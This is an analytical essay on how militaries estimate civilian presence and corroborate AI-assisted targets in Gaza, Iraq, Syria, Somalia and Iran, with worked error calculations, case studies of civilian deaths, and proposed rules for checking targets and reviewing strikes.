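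Even a perfect phone count and a perfect list would miss people who had moved in. On November 16, 2023, Israel bombed the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City, in what the IDF said was an attempt to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers told Kingsley's team that 52 were inside, because dozens of relatives had taken refuge with them. At least 42 died. The surrounding neighbourhood was largely empty, so at an occupancy rate of 25 percent the model would have estimated four people. At 100 percent it would have estimated 16, still less than a third of the people in the house.

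The slower method might have failed too. Phone reception had gone down across Gaza several hours before the strike, so an officer who tried to trace the residents' phones might have found none. During an outage, somebody has to watch the house or ask a person nearby to find out who is inside.

The army knew that displaced people were crowding together. On the map that officials showed The Washington Post, blue zones in the south held up to three times their normal population. A sector-wide figure can reflect such crowding, but it can't show that one house is packed in an otherwise empty neighbourhood.

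Crowding can also make an estimate too low for the houses on the target list even when it is correct for the sector. Suppose a sector has 20 buildings that each held 40 people, and exactly 25 percent of them remain, or 200 people. If they are spread evenly, each building holds 10. If they have gathered in five buildings for safety, those five hold 40 each and the other 15 are empty. The estimate is 10 per building in both cases, which is the correct average for the sector. But an army hunting militants bombs a house because it believes a man is at home there, and his presence is evidence that the house is one of the five. The estimate for the houses on the target list is then too low by a factor of four.

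Estimates can also be too high. Phones that seem to be in one neighbourhood may be in the next, which makes one sector look fuller than it is and the other emptier. For planned strikes on senior commanders, officers sometimes expected a very high toll. One of Abraham's sources said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. According to the Green Social Thought text, a resident told Abraham that people recovered around 50 bodies on the first day, counted some 200 wounded, and dug for four more days. The final toll may have been well below the estimate.

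In other known cases the estimate was too low. Common Dreams' *Post-10/7 Rules Allowed Hundreds of Civilian Deaths to Kill Single Hamas Member* summarizes testimony that Haaretz published in October 2026 about the strike on Ibrahim Biari, a battalion commander, in the Jabalia refugee camp. The IDF calculated that the strike would kill or wound about 100 people. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed, and an intelligence veteran said he and his colleagues came to believe that about 250 people had died. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (2025) reports that an Israeli strike on a school in 2025 killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. Reporters look for the worst cases, so these examples don't show the average error, but they make an undercount by half quite plausible.

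### Hours between the estimate and the strike

An estimate can also be out of date by the time of the attack. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the attack. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers had last checked where he was, and who was with him, seven hours before the strike. He had left by the time the bomb fell, and it killed two women.

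One of Abraham's sources described another gap. He and his colleagues understood that a target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house seven hours later, at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were still in the building. A second source said that he had attacked houses "many times" when the target was out. According to the Green Social Thought text, officers sometimes checked the location again before a strike, and sometimes decided it was enough that the target had been there in the last few hours.

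If, for example, 4 percent of the remaining targets leave the building each hour, 96 percent are still there after one hour, about 80 percent after five or six, and 75 percent after seven. The number of civilians also changes over those hours, and may well rise, since people who spend the day looking for food or water come back to sleep.

A delay also weakens the argument that there was no time for a better check. If the bomb won't fall for seven hours, someone could send a drone to look at the house, call a neighbour or at least confirm that the target is still inside.

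### The warnings and the army's reply

Starting in November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically inaccurate assessments, two senior American military officials told Kingsley. Israeli air force analysts raised similar concerns and urged colleagues throughout November and December to use drones more to check for civilians. According to internal military assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks. The air force was supposed to recheck the estimates of civilian presence but did not always do so.

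In its statement to Kingsley's team, the army said that its methods, including its use of digital technologies, "adhere to the rules of law", and that conditions in Gaza limited what precautions were feasible. It did not address questions about the model. In October 2023, an Israeli general, Udi Ben Muha, had told The New York Times that the phone-tracking system was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave officers the information they needed to make a decision.

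In its reply to Abraham, the IDF said that it individually assesses the expected collateral damage for each target. This is compatible with everything the witnesses say about the model, since an officer who multiplies a building's residents by its sector's occupancy rate has, in a sense, assessed that building individually. The army also told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage. To support this claim, it would have to compare its estimates with the actual number of deaths, which it rarely tried to count.

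Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers were still using the model in May 2025. They said green now meant that up to 20 percent of residents remained, so a house that had 10 people before the war counted as holding two. One said the army had marked his whole area of Khan Younis green although it plainly wasn't empty. That month, an airstrike in Khan Younis hit the home of two doctors, killing nine of their 10 children and fatally wounding the father. The army said it had targeted suspects and that the area had been evacuated. The article doesn't give the estimate for that house, so it isn't clear whether the model contributed to the decision to strike.

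Just Security calls the practice "statistical proportionality" and argues that it breaches the duty to take feasible precautions. The article accepts that for some strikes early in the war, perhaps many, nothing better may have been feasible and a rough number may have been preferable to none. But it argues that the duty applies to each attack, so this could not justify a general practice of striking without looking for better information. It adds that drones and border cameras let the IDF watch any building in Gaza within minutes.

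Another Just Security article points out that using a drone to verify a target may not be feasible if the drone is needed more elsewhere. This is a fair objection for any single strike, and a stronger one on a day with 750 strikes than on a day with 50. Drones also can't see through roofs. Children playing in a yard are good evidence that a family lives there, but an empty yard at three in the morning is weak evidence that no one is inside. A short drone check is therefore more useful for finding a reason to stop a strike than for confirming that a house is empty.

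Statistical estimates can be more accurate than intelligence reports under the right conditions. Just Security recounts that Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed it was 245. The mathematicians were estimating a national total from a sample of the tanks themselves, whereas the Gaza model infers the number of people in one house from phones spread over several blocks. Its results would be more useful if planners treated them as a first guess and tested them against a sample of buildings that someone had watched.

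### How the errors multiply

Besides underestimating the number of civilians nearby, planners may misidentify the target or strike after he has left. To see how these errors combine, suppose planners approve 1,000 strikes, each aimed at one supposed militant, and expect each to kill him and five civilians. But suppose the identification is right 90 percent of the time, the target is in the building 80 percent of the time, and there are twice as many civilians as estimated.

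The calculation assumes that everyone present dies, that the errors are unrelated to one another, and that the same number of civilians are in the building whether or not the target is. Of the 1,000 targets, 900 are militants, and 720 of those are present. Each strike kills 10 civilians, for a total of 10,000. The strikes also kill 80 men the army had misidentified as militants. Altogether, 10,080 civilians and 720 militants die, or 14 civilians for each militant, compared with the five the planners expected.

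In general:

*civilians per militant = (true civilians per strike + share of strikes that kill a misidentified man) ÷ share of strikes that kill a militant*

With these figures, that is (10 + 0.08) ÷ 0.72 = 14. The first two errors reduce the number of militants killed and the third increases the number of civilians killed, so together they raise the ratio of civilians to militants killed more than any one of them would alone.

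A lawyer who reviews the strikes for proportionality won't find these errors in the files. Proportionality is judged on what the commander expects, and all 1,000 files contain the same expectation of one militant and five civilians. The 280 strikes that will kill no militant look the same as the other 720. If the limit is 20 civilians, even the true figure of 10 would pass. Reviewing each file more carefully wouldn't help unless the reviewer also had new evidence about who was in the building.

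Part of the problem is foreseeable, though. An army that believes it is right about 90 percent of identities and 80 percent of locations should expect an average of 0.72 militants per strike. Five civilians per strike then becomes about seven per militant, even before correcting for the undercount. Planners miss this if they treat the target's identity and presence as already settled by earlier stages.

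### Which error matters most

The next table uses different inputs but keeps the number of strikes at 1,000. An undercount of 2 means twice as many civilians are present as planners estimated.

| Identification right | Target present | Undercount | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Civilians per militant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 90% | 100% | 1 | 900 | 5,100 | 5.7 |
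| 100% | 80% | 1 | 800 | 5,000 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 80% | 2 | 720 | 10,080 | 14 |
| 70% | 80% | 2 | 560 | 10,240 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 2 | 450 | 10,050 | 22.3 |
| 90% | 80% | 4 | 720 | 20,080 | 27.9 |

The civilian count matters most. Doubling it alone raises the ratio from 5 to 10, while the identification error alone raises it only to 5.7 and the absent targets alone to 6.3. The count can also be wrong by the widest margin. It was off by a factor of four in the building with 40 residents, and by a factor of 13 in the Malaka house if planners used a rate of 25 percent. The target's presence comes second, but could matter as much as the count if long delays meant that half the targets had gone.

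But the table doesn't show what a check achieves, because a good check cancels strikes. If analysts identified the 100 mistaken targets and the army left them alone, it would kill just as many militants and 1,080 fewer civilians. If someone confirmed each target's presence shortly before launch and called off the other 200 strikes, the army would again kill just as many militants, and it would spare 2,000 civilians. These checks are easy to justify even to a commander who cares only about killing militants.

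Accurate counting protects civilians only to the extent that the limits are strict. A correct count would show planners that each building holds 10 civilians instead of five. They would then have to cancel every strike or find another way to carry it out if the limit were five, but could go ahead with all of them if it were 20. With the higher limit, the better estimate would change only what the commander knew. Strict limits may also make accurate counting less popular with officers who have a daily number of targets to produce.

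The assumption that everyone dies affects the totals more than the ratio. About four in five people in the Malaka house died. If each person in the building, including the target, had an 80 percent chance of dying, the 1,000 strikes would kill 576 militants and 8,064 civilians, which is still 14 to 1. The ratio falls only if a strike is more likely to kill the target than the people near him, as in the Beirut apartment. If every strike killed the target when he was there, but only half of the other people, the ratio would be about 7 to 1. Large unguided bombs make that unlikely, and they can kill people in neighbouring buildings, whom the calculation leaves out.

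The errors may not be independent either. When a man leaves, he often takes his family with him, as in the strike at 3 a.m. If a building held half as many civilians when the target was away, the total would fall to 9,080 and the ratio to 12.6. A network outage has the opposite effect, because it can hide the target's departure and his neighbours' presence at the same time.

None of this estimates what happened in Gaza. In December 2023, an Israeli official told The Washington Post that the IDF had killed somewhat more than 5,000 Hamas fighters out of about 15,000 dead, or two civilians for each fighter. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that by May 2025 the army's own records listed about 8,900 militants as killed, 1,570 of them only probably. Those records imply a higher civilian share of 83 percent, or about five civilians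 for each militant.

That is far below 14 to 1, but it covers all deaths, including those of fighters killed in battle with no family nearby. The ratio for air strikes on homes could be much higher. The database also can't show which targets were misidentified, because a civilian whom the army wrongly listed as a militant would count as a dead militant.

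## After the strike: finding out whether corroboration was done

An investigator who wants to know whether anyone corroborated a target has to reconstruct what the analyst knew before the strike. For the farm in Gaza with the suspected rocket launcher, the investigator would need four records. The software's recommendation would show what it flagged, when, and from which photographs. A list of the confirming sources, each traced to an original intercept, image or informant, would show whether any was independent of those photographs. Time stamps would show whether the analyst had the file open for two hours or 20 seconds. A list of the dead would show whether the people in the house were the ones the planners expected.

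Knowing who died doesn't show whether the target was corroborated, because an unchecked target can turn out to be right. On a list that is 90 percent accurate, nine in ten strikes without corroboration would still be aimed at a member of an armed group. But mistaken deaths are a good guide to which files to open first. If an army attacked equal numbers of corroborated and unchecked people from the illustrative list of 37,000, with an error rate of 1.1 percent for the corroborated and 10 percent for the unchecked, about nine in ten of its mistaken targets would be unchecked.

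No public inquiry into the wars in Gaza and Iran has produced all four records for any one strike. In at least one earlier American case, the military said it could not tell whether software had helped choose the target.

### A strike the US military could not trace

On the night of February 2, 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that Project Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death in that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent,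 identified al-Rawi as the victim.

When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

Both statements can be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The second statement is more worrying because the military had investigated this strike and sent the family a letter of condolence, yet said it could not match the strike to an operation that its technology chief had publicly described. An expert quoted in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* said the claim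 raised "every red flag I can think of".

Agencies can label machine-made intelligence. Vice Admiral Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated products. But the label helps an investigator only if it stays attached to the finding through to the strike file, and this kind of information reportedly dropped out of Israeli commanders' reports as they moved up the chain of command.

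Even proof that Maven had found the car would not explain al-Rawi's death, because the car may have been a lawful target that analysts had properly corroborated. In that case, the planners' mistake was to miss a man standing beside it. The condolence letter, dated January 2025, did not describe how he died. His brother said the family had received no compensation.

### The vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State (ISIS), near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars and The Intercept, describes an attack about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

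A farm labourer named Barakat told NPR that helicopters hit him and two friends on their way home from a day's work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book, so for almost seven years outsiders had no reason to ask about it.

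As far as anyone can tell, the software was right that a vehicle was there. But a vehicle detection can't establish whether the people inside were a threat, and that was what needed corroboration. Corroboration is especially hard when humans have missed the vehicle, because nobody has seen where it came from or who got in. With American troops a few hundred metres away, the commander may also have had very little time. The unreleased review could show what else the commander knew, and whether anyone took the software's detection as a sign of hostility.

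### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether such software makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi therefore compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia for the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The counts below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from those counts.

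| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes in the first period, a rise of that size would occur by chance about one time in four.

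Maven was one of several changes. In March 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this meant the military needed only "reasonable certainty", rather than "near certainty", that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without new software.

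The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines roughly 15 months under the strict standard with nine under the looser one. Splitting that period at March 2017 would show whether deaths per strike had already risen by the summer of 2017. If they had, the new rules would be a better explanation than Maven.

Software could still have contributed. Maven was meant to find more targets faster. Manson's book reports that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, though Shabibi does not apply that figure to Somalia. To measure Maven's effect, a researcher would have to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes AI's role in civilian harm "nigh impossible"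 to establish from a large sample.

Shabibi mainly concludes, fairly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a more modest claim than the headline figures might lead readers to expect. Palantir told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven.

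The counts are also uncertain. In The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars estimated that between 71 and 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, while the military admitted to two. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so Airwars must have added or reassessed cases since. It can be hard to tell whose aircraft dropped a bomb. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported".

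### Israeli reviews that rarely counted the dead

Israeli military planners made a civilian estimate before each strike, so the military had the predictions that researchers in Somalia lacked. It could have tested the occupancy model simply by comparing those estimates with the number of people who died. But 11 officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians, even when it reviewed a strike, which made it almost impossible to assess the model's accuracy.

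Reviewers could have exposed a large error in the model's predictions before most of the war's bombs fell by carefully counting the civilians who had been in a few dozen buildings struck in October 2023. If the model had predicted 200 civilians in a sample of 40 buildings and reviewers had found that 400 were there, planners would have known to double their estimates.

Counting the dead would have been hard in places, and a careless count could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Hazem Malaka, who survived the November 2023 strike on his family's house, said that most of the 42 or more people killed never entered the official records because their bodies stayed under the rubble and never reached a hospital. A reviewer who checked only hospital registers might have found about as many deaths as the model would have predicted for that house, and concluded that the model worked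 well. The surviving brothers gave reporters a family tree with names, and photographs of many of the dead.

Casualty recorders can count the dead but seldom know how many deaths the planners expected. According to Kingsley, Airwars documented 136 Israeli strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. The rules at the time allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike, so some of these tolls could have matched what officers had approved. Others may have been several times the estimate. Without the estimates, an outsider can't tell whether planners miscounted the civilians or decided to accept their deaths.

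Discipline was rare too. By December 2024, Kingsley's team knew of only two officers the military had fired over the air campaign. Those two had overseen a drone strike on foreign aid workers whom officers mistook for militants. The military said a panel was investigating hundreds of other strikes, but nobody had faced charges.

The army did keep a tally of dead militants, the database of about 8,900 names that +972 Magazine and the Guardian revealed in 2025. Its total can be used to check officials' public claims about how many fighters Israel had killed. It may be too low, since the army will have killed some fighters whose names it didn't know or whose deaths it couldn't confirm.

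The overall civilian share of deaths is a poor guide to whether analysts identified people correctly. The reported share of 83 percent, combined with the 8,900 listed fighters, implies about 52,000 deaths. If one in ten of those fighters, or nearly 900 people, were really civilians, the civilian share would rise only to about 85 percent.

An investigator would learn more by drawing a few hundred names from the list at random and looking for evidence from outside the army's surveillance, such as a funeral notice from Hamas's military wing, an employment record or a neighbour's account. Hamas may hide some of its losses, so a missing notice would not prove that a man was a civilian. The check could still produce an error rate that doesn't depend on the data behind Lavender's scores.

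The Associated Press investigation of February 2025 shows how much reporters can learn about a single strike without the file. In November 2023, an Israeli air strike hit a car in southern Lebanon and killed three young sisters and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that AI had probably helped to pinpoint a house and that other intelligence could have placed a suspect there. He said people in the target room then decided to hit a car that had left the house. He said the error could have come at any stage, from flagging the wrong house to following the wrong car.

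The military denied using AI in the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target, which is the question that matters for corroboration. Two good sources for the house would not have established who was in the car, and only the file could show whether anyone checked that.

### What 1,311 American files contain

People made such mistakes long before targeting software was common. The best baseline is a 2021 New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the newspaper reproduces. The Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential US assessments of reports that air strikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018. Maven reached Iraq and Syria only in December 2017, so nearly all of these strikes must have happened without it.

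The military judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The Times also visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. Its reporters found the two main targeting errors far more often than the military had.

| Error | Share of cases in the military's files | Share of cases at sites the Times visited | Share of deaths and injuries at those sites |
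|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Failing to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |

The visited sites were not a random sample, so the 17 percent figure can't be applied to the whole air war. Part of the gap probably comes from the military's methods. Across all 1,311 assessments, its investigators visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mostly on aerial video, and the unit that carried out a strike often reviewed it too. A reviewer who watches the kind of footage that misled the strike team is likely to make the same mistake, as is an analyst who corroborates a target using the data behind the recommendation.

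After a strike in Mosul in January 2017, for example, the military believed it had hit a house that only ISIS fighters used. Its reviewers watched 82 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no civilian casualties, and dismissed the report that there had been any. In September 2020, after years of questions from the Times, the Pentagon acknowledged that sixteen civilians had died.

Some reviewers found out whether anyone had corroborated a target. After strikes in Tabqa, Syria, killed at least 10 civilians in March 2017, reviewers discovered that the intelligence for each of two supposed ISIS headquarters rested on a single report from months before. The file on one building contained a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence to corroborate the judgement that only ISIS used it. This failure did not depend on software, and reviewers could identify it from the file alone. Such files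 typically drew on the intelligence about the target, the civilian estimate, and video and chat logs from the strike, which cover much of what an investigator would want.

The military made little use of this material. Its forms had no boxes for specific causes of a fatal error, so nobody could easily count how often a single outdated report had led to a strike. Only about a quarter of the files included any further review, recommendation or lesson. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, worked on a 2018 study of civilian deaths that could have analysed the assessments together, but the published report omitted the analysis he had prepared.

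These percentages can't be compared with Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent, because the files cover only strikes that someone said had harmed civilians. They show what went wrong in known cases, not how often strikes in general went wrong. They do show that human targeting was already unreliable before software arrived.

A later American inquiry was much more thorough. In May 2023, a Hellfire missile in north-western Syria killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a former bricklayer who was tending sheep. Central Command first said it had hit a senior al-Qaeda leader. According to Space War, investigators interviewed more than 40 witnesses and visited sites in the United States, Iraq and Jordan. CBS News' *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian* (2024) reports that the investigators confirmed Masto was a civilian, found that the strike had complied with the law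 of war, and recommended no accountability action. The summary came out almost a year after his death, though people on social media had named him at the time.

### The loss of staff and data for reviews

The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan to improve how the military tracks, investigates and reduces civilian harm. Its internal watchdog, the DoW Office of Inspector General, assessed the results in May 2026 in *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026). DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon.

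The inspector general found that officials had begun winding down the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction program without formally deciding to end it. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other jobs, and some funding had ended. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law also requires. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm and suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption.

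Staff numbers make that defence hard to accept. The centre had 40 people at the beginning of 2025 and was due to become fully operational that year, but The Intercept (2026) reports that cuts left it with seven civilians and two members of the military.

The loss of data affects reviews of strikes more directly. The inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. In the same week, according to The Intercept (2026), the top US commander in the war with Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database could have helped corroborate those reports. The military had also been investigating the Minab school strike for two months, so it could examine such a report when it chose to.

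Just Security points out that the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and that the successor's earlier ties to it raised concerns about independence, though many of the report's findings match outside research. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Because the inspector general was evaluating a programme, even a fully independent report would not have established whether anyone corroborated a given target. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) wrote in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash might lead to the programme's partial restoration.

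With fewer people inside to look for harm, the military depends more on outsiders to report it. The Pentagon's report on 2025, described in CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), accepted that civilians were killed in three incidents in Yemen, all referred by Airwars. Strikes on a port and a detention centre killed 80 and 68 civilians respectively. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) records at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the same campaign. The military can also improve on outsiders' figures. In the third incident, an attack on a house in Sanaa, it counted five dead where Airwars had found three or four.

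### What each kind of inquiry can establish

The four main kinds of inquiry have access to different evidence.

| Kind of inquiry | What it can establish | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Insider testimony | What analysts understood the rule to be, and whether a witness's own unit followed it | How many strikes lacked a second source |
| Internal military review | Which sources were in a target's file, how old they were and who approved them | Who died, if nobody visits the site or speaks to survivors |
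| Casualty recording | Who died, where and when, and whether harm is rising | What the planners knew, or whether software recommended the target |
| UN investigation | Whether the available evidence supports a finding that a state broke the law | What the file contained, unless the state hands it over |

Insider testimony has revealed more about skipped checks in Gaza than any other source, but it is much weaker on the results of individual strikes, which intelligence officers may never learn.

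UN investigators can interview survivors and assess whether a strike was lawful, as the mission on Iran did over the Minab strike, but they may be unable to establish even who dropped a bomb. In November 2025, fighting and air strikes around Jamaame in southern Somalia killed 12 civilians, according to a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that the network's data cannot show which forces were responsible for each death. The recorded deaths occurred from November 16 to 18, while the US confirmed strikes on November 14 and 15. US Africa Command found too little evidence to link its strikes to the reported deaths and did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

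Investigators do best when one kind of evidence leads to another. In al-Rawi's case, casualty recorders supplied a name, and the Pentagon's annual review confirmed that a civilian had died. An official's earlier boast to a reporter raised the question of whether AI was involved, which only the military's own file could have answered.

Even with access to the file, internal reviewers can miss a failure to corroborate a target, because they tend to check whether the strike followed procedure. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The investigation acknowledged the deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures. Such a finding may be accurate, but it shows that the target was corroborated only if the procedures required corroboration. Under the protocol that B. described for junior militants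 in Gaza, an officer who listened for a man's voice and then approved the target had followed the rules. A review would have found no violation, even though nobody had corroborated the target.

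## Rules that can hold under pressure, and how to test them

Reviewers can enforce only what a rule requires, so an army that wants corroboration to continue under pressure needs a rule that exposes shortcuts. Israel's pre-war rule required two sources, but no public account mentions a limit on how fast analysts could work or an end date for exceptions. American guidance recommends rechecking old targets but sets no age limit for records.

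The table lists seven additions that would address failures in the cases. An "inference" is an idea that follows from those failures but has no known sponsor.

| Addition to the rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on approvals, set by analyst hours | Checks get shorter as recommendations multiply | Fewer strikes or more analysts | Inference |
| Labels showing which findings came from software | Commanders can't see what a finding rests on | Extra work and some risk to secret sources | In use for one US agency's products |
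| A written test of independence | Two entries in a file share one origin | Slower checks and more real targets left unconfirmed | A weaker version is before the House; the test is an inference |
| An expiry date on every confirmation | A school stays listed as a naval base | Regular rechecking | US guidance recommends rechecks; automatic expiry is an inference |
| A named senior authority for any relaxation, with automatic return to the normal rule | Nobody knows who loosened the rule or whether it came back | Delay, and personal exposure for the officer who signs | Inference, though two Senate bills have related provisions |
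| Logs of sources and time spent | Nobody can reconstruct the check | Storage, security and staff resentment | Senate bills propose records of target data; timing is an inference |
| Planted errors | Nobody knows how many mistakes reviewers miss | Staff time and the danger of a false target escaping | Inference |

### Limits on pace and exceptions

An army can work out how many targets its staff can check in a day:

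*checks per day = analyst hours available ÷ hours per check*

Thirty analysts on eight-hour shifts have 240 hours. If a proper check takes two hours, they can examine, and therefore approve, at most 120 targets. A commander who wants 200 has to find 20 more analysts, wait until the next day or openly ask for a shorter check. Rejections should count as completed work, so that finding a mistake doesn't lower an analyst's total.

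Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the main Senate proposals and reports that no bill before the Senate deals with the pace of AI-enabled operations. It quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war. That is an average of 500 targets a day. If each check took two hours, checking them all would occupy 125 analysts working eight-hour days, unless staff had checked the targets before the war.

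The nearest proposal is much weaker. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. The rule is meant for autonomous weapons, but if an army applied the same minimum to target lists, B.'s 20-second check in Gaza would be four times as long as required.

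Any limit needs exceptions, and an exception can easily become the new rule. No public account identifies who cut the corroboration requirement for Lavender or shows that it was restored. A written exception could name the officer responsible, the reason and the units covered, and expire after, say, 72 hours unless the same officer signs again. Some officers might routinely renew it every three days, but an investigator could then count how many times each had signed.

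Two U.S. Senate bills contain parts of this idea. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security reports that this officer would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* would let the defense secretary waive its ban on autonomous killing only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system made no more errors than a human operator. Neither provision covers an order that lets analysts use fewer sources.

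### Independent sources, labels and expiry dates

The nearest thing to a legal duty of corroboration is a U.S. House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced in July. For five years, anyone using an autonomous or AI-enabled system to apply force would have to verify its targets with a secondary source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The military would also have to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping each use of force.

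This wording addresses who or what produced the second source, but not whether it shares the first one's errors. The phone records behind a Lavender score are not AI-generated, so an analyst could satisfy the bill by rereading them. In Minab, people had entered the naval base in the database themselves, so if Maven recommended the site because of that entry, the same entry could serve as the second source.

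The bill also does not define "artificial intelligence-enabled system". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the requirement as covering AI-generated targets, but a Pentagon lawyer might argue that Maven is planning software and that the weapon is an ordinary missile.

To test whether two sources are independent, an analyst could answer two questions in writing: how might the first source be wrong, and if it were wrong in that way, would the second source still confirm the target? For the farm in Gaza, an intercepted call would pass this test, but a second photograph would not. For a man on Lavender's list, the analyst might write that someone else could now be using his phone, so another record from the same phone would not count as corroboration. Writing the answers takes only a few minutes, but finding a source that passes may take days, and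 for some real militants no such source will exist.

Labels help reviewers check those answers. Gary Corn, the former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that commanders or their advisers have to know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it. Whitworth's agency already labels its AI-generated products. A useful label in a strike file would also have to identify the original intercept, image or informant. A code number could hide an informant's name and still show that two reports came from the same person.

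Different facts need different expiry dates. A building's use might stay confirmed for a year, but a man's presence in it for only an hour. A review should not renew a confirmation unless it draws on newer evidence, since several people apparently reviewed the Minab site without correcting its entry. Rechecking 10,000 fixed targets for an hour each per year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time analysts. A target would drop off the list if nobody renewed it, so whoever wanted to strike it would have to do the recheck.

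### Logs and planted errors

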